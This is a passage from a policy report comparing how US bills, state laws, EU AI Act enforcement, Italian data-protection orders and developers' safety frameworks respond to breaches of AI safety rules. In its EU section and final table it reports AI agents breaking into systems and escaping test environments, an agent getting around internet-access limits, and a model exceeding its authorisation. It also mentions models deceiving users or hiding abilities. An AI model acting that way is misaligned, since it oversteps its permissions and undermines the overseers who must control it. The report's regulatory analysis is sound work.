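On the narrower reading, a developer could reply to a damning report that it disagreed and leave the model running. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the developer had made the corrections, but would have no clear power to restrict the model if the developer had not. European aviation authorities can restrict an airline that misses the deadline for a Level 2 finding, because it then receives a Level 1 finding.

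The verifier at least has a reason to report problems. It must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the models fell short because the developer refused to make them. Gujarat's pollution auditors had no comparable reason under the old system. But AI developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as Gujarat's plants did their auditors, so the threat of losing the licence has to outweigh the wish to keep a client.

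### Emergency orders

Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model directly, and only after finding that developing, deploying or internally using it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

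An order may cover the whole model, or only certain users, purposes or means of access. It may also apply only while particular safeguards are missing. For example, the Secretary could block advanced biology questions until the developer in Breach B runs its test, and leave everything else available.

The process has two stages:

- *A provisional order* needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to cure the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days, and no court can review it in that time except on constitutional grounds.
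- *A final order* needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on the provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer waits until the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Defying the order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

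An audit finding could help to justify such an order but would seldom be enough. After Breach B, the auditor knows that a test is missing but not whether the model is dangerous. The Secretary has the burden of proof, whereas under Chapman the side that gained from the error must show that it was harmless. If the developer never ran the test, the Secretary also has no bad result from it to cite.

The height of the threshold depends on how "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, not the catastrophe itself. The Secretary could argue that an untested model with a 2% chance of a dangerous defect presents a foreseeable and material risk today. A developer would reply that almost every powerful model presents some risk today, so this reading would make "imminent" redundant. The developer's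 reading better fits the rest of the section, which sets short deadlines and makes an exception for dangers too urgent to allow notice.

### The dispute over acting earlier

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more "upstream" tools, so that officials could push companies to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require no harm. For instance, developers must report the theft of a model's weights even if the thief never uses them.

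Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a company reported a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. The bill would therefore not cover a skipped test.

Supporters of a narrow trigger can point to the powers officials use without one. In a commentary on the bill's June draft, the Institute for Law & AI objects to the use of legally questionable powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process, and it wants Congress to fix this soon. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the export controls on Anthropic's models, which led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a de facto market ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have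 to give reasons, hold a hearing if the company asked for one and lift the order once the danger had passed. But these protections apply only when officials justify a restriction by an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who gave a different reason could still use other powers.

A power to shut down a company's main product for 45 days without ordinary court review should have a high threshold. A political appointee holds it, and a broad trigger would let that person threaten any developer whose report is overdue. But that doesn't justify having no sanction between a fine and an emergency shutdown. Congress could let the Under Secretary set a deadline for a missing test and bar the developer from taking new customers if it missed the deadline. The developer would have an immediate right to go to court. For Breach B, this would put pressure on the developer within days, without anyone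 having to claim that a catastrophe was near.

### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

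By then, Democrats had won both houses of the next Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. According to Broadband Breakfast, she published an outline on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later.

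On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could be included in a final law. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced, and President Trump, who would have to sign it, has resisted measures that might slow the industry. The FRONTIER Act is therefore better evidence of what legislators from both parties could agree on in July than of what developers will have to do in 2027.

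### What the states have enacted

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow a framework, and a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaching this requirement. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and the law does not multiply the fine by the number of days a violation lasts. A California court could therefore impose at most $1 million for Breach B, even if the developer left the model untested for six months. SB 53 does not provide for suspension or require an outside audit.

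New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three states' frontier AI laws to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

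Two California bills concern the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which could help keep out dishonest ones but would not determine what happens after they report a finding. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. A developer that lost its certificate could have kept its model running, but without that protection. The loss would have mattered most to developers that expected their models to hurt somebody, and would have done little to deter one that wrongly believed its untested model was safe.

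Congress may override these state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of a clause in the FRONTIER Act that stops states from imposing new duties on developers in safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

The table compares the federal proposals with California's law.

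| Measure | Who checks or decides | What triggers it | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, framework (bill) | A yearly outside auditor reports; a court decides | The developer breaks its framework | $1 million a day | Possibly, through an order to comply |
| FRONTIER Act, registration (bill) | The Under Secretary keeps the register | The developer has no current statement | $10,000 a day | Yes, until the developer files |
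| FRONTIER Act, emergency order (bill) | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million a day for defiance | Yes, wholly or in part |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security | A covered incident | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Yes |
| SB 53 (California law) | The state attorney general sues; no outside audit | The developer breaks its framework | $1 million per violation | No provision for it |

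### The stricter rule for federal agencies

The federal government has a tougher rule for AI that its own agencies use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. A system that helps decide who receives a benefit could qualify.

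Agencies had one year to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI systems. They must test each system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and ensure that a human can intervene. People affected by its decisions must have a way to appeal. If a system lacks these safeguards, the agency must safely stop using it.

Nobody has to show that the system made a wrong decision or that a proper test would have revealed a fault. This is close to the first of the four rules, that every breach suspends the deployment, except that an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary.

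The waiver handles the hospital problem better than a general reluctance to suspend. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs could keep an AI tool its doctors needed, but a named official would have to explain why and answer for the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act's approach, a developer can keep its model running without explaining why stopping would be worse. The waiver's weakness is that the official works for the agency that wants the system.

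The OMB rule is hard to apply to developers unchanged. An agency that stops using a system mainly affects its own work, while a developer that withdraws a model interrupts every customer at once. The memorandum's safeguards also concern how an agency uses AI, so an agency could meet all of them while using the model from Breach B. It would test whether the model made good decisions about benefits, not whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

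### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 is one page long and voluntary. According to the National Law Review, it has four layers, under which each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports. The committee should also make sure the company corrects the problems identified in those reports.

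The accord sets no deadline for corrections and does not say what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. If the auditor reported Breach C, the accord would allow the committee either to suspend the model until the safety review had taken place or to let managers hold the review at their convenience while customers kept using the model. The accord also sets no standards for the auditor's qualifications or independence. The company doesn't have to publish the report, so outsiders might never learn which course the committee chose.

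The Cato Institute thinks the accord may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. It also warns that, with the government's role undefined, a developer cannot tell whether a favourable audit would protect it from legal action, or whether officials might respond to a bad one with something much harsher than a fine.

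The Commission could probably do more about a missing audit than about an adverse audit report. A company that promised to hire an auditor and never did would clearly have broken its promise. But if it did hire one, and kept the model running while it worked on the problems in the report, it would have a good defence, because it never promised to stop running the model.

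## What European Union law attaches to a breach

Under the European Union's AI Act, an authority can demand changes to a dangerous system even if it follows every rule, but must give a company time to correct faulty paperwork, such as a missing form, before restricting its system. The Act regulates AI systems as products, much like lifts or toys, and national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, enforce most of these rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build.

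### Danger and paperwork

Article 79 of the Act applies when an authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Nobody has to have suffered harm, because the test in the product-safety law behind this article is only whether a product could do more damage than is acceptable. The authority then evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must tell the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little in that time, the authority must take provisional steps to restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system.

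Articles 82 and 83 apply to high-risk systems, which the Act singles out because of their use, for example in recruitment or medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 82* allows an authority to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, which is useful when an adequacy review shows that the rules themselves are too weak. The Commission's *Article 83* covers seven formal breaches, including a missing CE marking (the label showing that a product meets EU rules), a missing or faulty declaration of conformity (the company's signed statement that the product meets those rules), and technical documents that the company cannot produce.

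| Article | What the authority finds | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Require correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, then restrict the system if the company does too little |
| 82 | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | Require the company to remove the risk by a set date |
| 83 | A high-risk system has one of seven formal faults | Require correction, then restrict or withdraw the system if the fault persists |

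A skipped safety test is not among the seven formal breaches. If the model in Breach B were part of a high-risk system, an authority could argue that the missing test alone was reason enough to suspect a risk and open an evaluation under Article 79. After an adverse finding, the developer would have at most about three weeks to correct the problem. If the authority saw no particular danger, it could still demand a correction under general product-safety law, but without Article 79's short deadline.

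Letting a company correct its paperwork first makes sense if it did the work and only forgot the form. In the German asylum case, the CJEU similarly declined to treat missing records as proof of unlawful processing. But a declaration of conformity may be missing because nobody checked whether the system conformed, so an authority that finds one missing should ask for the supporting test results before accepting a newly signed declaration.

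### When these rules apply

Article 79 and *Article 83* both apply from 2 August 2026, according to an independent online edition of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that date but postponed most of the duties that these articles enforce. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

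Authorities will therefore have very little to apply Articles 82 and 83 to before December 2027. But they can already use Article 79 to enforce rules that now apply, such as the ban on certain manipulative systems.

High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are exempt until their designs change significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the testing duties for years by releasing a system in November 2027 and not significantly changing its design. Age doesn't make an untested system safer, so the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, but it does spare companies from having to test every existing product at once.

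The Omnibus also put the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge of most systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If the Office suspects a breach, it can inspect the company's premises, question staff and appoint outside auditors. The company may offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. Otherwise, the Office tells the company its preliminary findings. If it then confirms the breach, it orders the company to comply within a reasonable period.

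A company that ignores such an order risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum is €5 million a day. This is about what a full suspension cost the developer in the earlier example, so refusing to comply would save little or nothing. The FRONTIER Act's daily maximum, by contrast, does not rise with company size.

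### Powers over general-purpose models

The capability test in Breach B concerns the model itself, so a different set of powers applies. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce their "systemic" (large-scale) risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards technical dialogues with developers as a "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient, so the Commission would probably start by talking to the developer.

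Those powers would let the Commission deal with Breach B in stages:

- *Asking for documents.* Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request the developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In Breach B, dated test reports would show that staff tested the wrong version.
- *Testing the model.* The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
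- *Requesting measures.* Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- *Imposing a fine.* The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently.

The Commission's power to test the model is especially useful when a test is missing, because the Commission could have its own experts run the test and request a restriction if the model failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. Commerce Secretary would have no result from the missing test to cite.

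It is less clear whether the Commission could request a restriction before it had a result. One clause of Article 93 lets it request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. That clause omits Article 55, which contains the duty to test for systemic risks. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". But the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model sets only the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate.

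The Commission could argue that restricting an untested model for a few days is appropriate while it waits for the test result. A developer would answer that it makes little sense to require serious concern for a mild measure but not for a recall. The wording favours the Commission. The developer's objection would be strong against a long suspension but much weaker against a pause lasting only as long as the test.

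The Commission makes requests under Article 93, but a developer that refuses one can be fined under Article 101. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum fine is about €1.1 billion. If a suspension would cost that company €5 million a day, and it cared only about money and expected the maximum fine for refusing, it would accept any suspension shorter than about 219 days. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a test missing for six months should lead to a larger fine than one missing for a week.

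### What the Code of Practice asks

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, and most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. Its safety chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework and assess at least once a year whether it has followed it. The signatory must do this assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe a lapse has materially undermined its compliance.

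In the assessment, the company must list and explain every departure from the framework since the previous assessment. If a departure could happen again, the company must also make a plan to prevent it. In the hypothetical case, the developer would have to explain why the executive in Breach C bypassed the safety committee, and probably change its release procedure so that nobody could do so again.

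The company's duty to suspend the model depends on risk, not on whether the company departed from the framework. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, it must take suitable measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

The Code also requires signatories to give the AI Office a report that justifies releasing each model, and to update it if they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. Breach B would trigger the duty to update if the report relied on the earlier version's score. The developer would have to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable, and could hardly do so without testing the released version. The developer would probably only need to record Breach A, the late report, in the yearly assessment.

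The weakness is that the company assesses its own compliance, so an executive who bypassed the committee may be able to influence how the company describes the omission. Signing the Code brings some advantage, since the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting a fine, but it would be perverse to credit a company for a commitment it broke.

### The first formal steps

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests for information. In one, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training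 data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins their agents had carried out during tests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said some companies were under pressure and might release products without enough testing. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

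*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market.

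The official's position is close to an outcome test. If two developers skipped the same precaution before release, the Act would apply only to the one whose agents got out. This may be the most the Commission can do without regulating private research, but it gives developers little reason to take precautions until something goes wrong. The developer in Breach B could not rely on the official's position, because its model is already on sale.

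KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Nobody yet knows how the Commission would respond to a skipped test that caused no visible damage.

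### Audits of large online platforms

The EU has more experience with audits under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly outside audit. The auditor's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Failing a single duty makes it negative, so the number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how badly the platforms behaved.

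If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends corrections and a timetable. The platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe what it will do instead. The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and included negative opinions on several large platforms, all of which stayed online. A negative opinion therefore starts a correction plan, as a material weakness does for a company's accounts.

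The Commission can act without waiting for an audit. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, before the first audit reports existed. Two years later it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. It set deadlines for X to correct these faults and let the network keep operating.

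The Commission acted much faster on TikTok Lite, a case that closely resembles Breach B. In April 2024 TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain, with a scheme that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. Users could exchange these for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not done so and worried that the scheme could be addictive, especially for children.

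The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards scheme throughout the EU. TikTok suspended the scheme two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it permanently. The Commission had not proved that the scheme had made anybody addicted, but it had a specific reason to fear harm in addition to the missing assessment. The suspension also disrupted little, because TikTok's ordinary services kept running and the scheme was only weeks old. Suspending a model that hospitals have used for six months would probably disrupt more, which makes it a harder case.

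### The Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has stopped AI services before finishing its investigations. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It accused the company of four main breaches. It said OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data and had no adequate legal basis for using so much of it to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing prevented young children from using it, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13.

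OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month:

- OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data and on what legal basis.
- It had to let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask it to correct or delete false information about them.
- It had to ask users in Italy to confirm their age.
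- It had to submit a plan for a proper age-verification system by the end of May and introduce the system by the end of September.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. OpenAI had to correct the faults it could fix quickly before the service came back, but the Garante let it add the age-verification system, which needed new technology, later. The order therefore combined a suspension with remedy in operation. A regulator could do the same after Breaches B and C by requiring the developer to run the missing test and convene the safety committee before restoring the model, then letting it redesign its release procedure while customers used the model.

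The Garante acted much faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a popular chatbot. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected to their refusal to cooperate, their inadequate privacy notice, and their lack of a representative in the EU.

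Under Article 83 of the AI Act, a company can correct a formal breach such as a missing representative while its system stays on the market. DeepSeek had no representative and also refused to accept the Garante's authority, so the regulator had no reason to expect a correction. OpenAI negotiated and received a list of conditions within two weeks, but the Garante published no such list for DeepSeek.

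Critics of the Garante can fairly object that it cut off a service many people used, over suspected breaches, before OpenAI had a full chance to answer. The case for acting first was that the suspected violations continued every day the service ran, as they also would with an untested model. Both orders had limited effect, because people in Italy could disguise their location to reach a blocked service, and the Garante could not recall the model weights that DeepSeek had published.

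## What AI companies have promised and what has stopped their systems so far

Under most of the American and European rules, the company makes the first decision after an audit. It could make that decision in advance by stating in its safety framework what it will do after a bad finding.

### Three responses to a failed review

Homewood and colleagues describe three promises a company could make before commissioning an outside review of its compliance. The reviews they discuss are voluntary, so nobody could force a company to choose a strict promise.

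A company could decide that a review's findings will never delay training or releasing its models. The review would then cause little disruption, which may appeal to a company that has never had one before. But managers would have little reason to correct the problems the reviewer finds, and outsiders would have no assurance that they will.

A company could instead delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas, naming both before the review begins. For example, it might promise not to release a new model while its method for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has a known fault. This would give staff a reason to correct the most important faults. The drawbacks are higher costs and less support for reviews inside the company, because employees may resent having to satisfy a reviewer before they can continue their work.

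The strictest promise is to delay those actions until the company complies in every area. This creates the strongest incentive to comply and gives outsiders the most assurance, but a late form could delay a release as long as a missing test could.

Both kinds of delay risk hasty fixes, because people who want to release a model will favour whatever repair ends the delay soonest. After Breach C, for instance, the developer could convene its safety committee for ten minutes, record an approval and carry on. A company could guard against this by letting the reviewer decide when the delay ends.

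Homewood and colleagues also suggest that a company might first want to check that it agrees with the findings. This protects the company from a reviewer's mistakes, but it also gives the company a way to avoid keeping its promise. The developer in Breach B could reject the finding by arguing that the last round of training was too minor to need a new test. For the promise to mean much, someone other than the developer would have to settle that disagreement.

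The paper combines its options into "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" packages. Even the comprehensive package delays actions only for key areas, though it covers more of them than the "more ambitious" one. This is close to the rule that breaches in areas named beforehand lead to suspension.

However, the examples that Homewood and colleagues give are all actions a company takes at a particular moment: training a model, deploying it inside the company or to the public, releasing its weights and activating new capabilities. The developer in Breach B had already released its model in March. It could meet the wording of its promise by delaying its next model, while leaving the untested one running. To cover a system already in use, the company would have to list continued operation among the actions it will stop.

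The timing of reviews matters for the same reason. Both of the stronger packages involve a review every 12 months, so a breach just after one review could go unnoticed for almost a year. A review before each release would find a missing test before any customer depended on the model, when a delay would cause little disruption. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist such reviews because they could hold up a launch.

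### Audit conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds. Under this rule, if an auditor had approved the earlier version of the model in Breach B on the assumption that its weights would not change, the final round of training would have ended that approval without anyone having to accuse the developer of a breach.

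An expired approval does not automatically stop a model from running. Expiry would matter more if customers could buy only models with a current audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. Under such rules, a public hospital might have to stop using the model in Breach B, or at least justify an exception, while private customers kept using it.

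They would also give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, after the company has had a chance to correct factual errors. In Breach C, other senior people would then know that an executive had bypassed the safety committee. The board would still have to decide whether to withdraw the model.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

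The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise depends on whether Anthropic has broken its own rules. The company adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

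The policy has a separate procedure for breaches. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and can choose who receives the report. If Anthropic confirms a breach, it will take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It will promptly tell its board if the breach involves a material safety risk, and may tell the public.

"Proportional" could cover anything from a reminder to a withdrawal. This is in effect the third of the four rules, under which material breaches lead to suspension, except that the company decides which breaches are material and does not commit to suspension even for those. That flexibility is useful when a report is late, but when a capability test is missing, it leaves the decision to people who would lose revenue from a suspension.

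Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. The reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures, not how well they worked, so the review is close to a compliance audit. But the promise of corrective action applies to reports from staff, and Anthropic does not specify in the clause on the outside review what it will do with the findings. On a literal reading, Anthropic would therefore have to correct Breach C if an employee reported it but not if the reviewer found it, a gap it could close by adding one sentence.

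Skipping some of the steps that the policy does require would closely resemble Breach C. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must approve each report on the risks of Anthropic's models. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. An executive who released a model on that argument without their approval would break an important rule, but the policy does not specify whether the model would have to be withdrawn.

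In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI similarly promises to investigate reported breaches and take proportional action. The framework's firm conditions concern capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI commits not to release a model rated "High" in any risk area until it has put safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also tied a possible hold on development or deployment to dangerous capabilities, and it set no specific consequence for a missed procedural step.

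### Anthropic's missed steps in 2024

The clearest published example of a developer reporting its own breaches comes from October 2024. Anthropic (2026) lists four instances from the first year of its policy on the policy's web page:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tasks in its test of how well a model works on its own, although the policy could be read as requiring a change to the policy first.
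- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The tests in one subject were not designed to show that the model had the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk, and its account mentions no restriction on any model. The company lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the rule about changing tests, began tracking gaps in its testing techniques, and noted in the policy that its methods could not yet measure the safety margin with confidence.

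The late evaluations look like Breach A, and even a strict regulator would probably have excused them. Anthropic says the extra three days improved the tests. The third instance is more serious, because a weak test can make a capable model look safe. It partly resembles Breach B, although testing the right model with incomplete techniques still produces more evidence than testing the wrong version. Anthropic disclosed the limitation in its internal capability report and thought it unlikely to have hidden much.

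The published account includes no outside confirmation of these judgements, and three of the four responses involved changing or clarifying the rule that Anthropic had not fully met. That could be sensible, since a rule that forces staff to rush their tests is a bad one, but it could also become a habit of lowering the standard after each failure. An outside reviewer could help tell the two apart by checking whether the new rule controls the risk as well as the old one.

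Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list. If the public or a regulator had responded by demanding a suspension, other companies would have learned to keep such lists private.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The company applied the classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

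Within days, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said the framework required these safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

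OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model could also act independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests had not shown that kind of independence, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range independence. OpenAI had acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on indirect ones.

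OpenAI may always have intended its reading of the framework, but a clarification published with the model that needs it is weak evidence of that. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A similar argument applies to a safety framework, since its author could have made it clear.

The dispute also shows a problem with any rule that suspends a model automatically. Somebody would first have had to decide whether there was a breach, and the company and its critics disagreed about what a single condition meant. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Without a body that interprets frameworks quickly, a model can stay in use for months before anyone settles whether the developer should have released it.

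### Six stops and what set them off

The following stops range from one robotaxi company's permits to a model that its developer never released.

| Case | What set it off | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | An injury, and misrepresented safety information | Driverless cars in California | No end date |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A reported way around the model's safeguards | The whole model, for all users | 19 days |
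| OpenAI, August 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face in July | Training meant to prepare models for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Break-ins by its models during badly configured tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent that got around limits on internet access | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until October, when training resumed offline |
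| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests in which the model went beyond what it was authorised to do | A public release planned for October | Open-ended when reported |

### Cruise's driverless permits

In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a human driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

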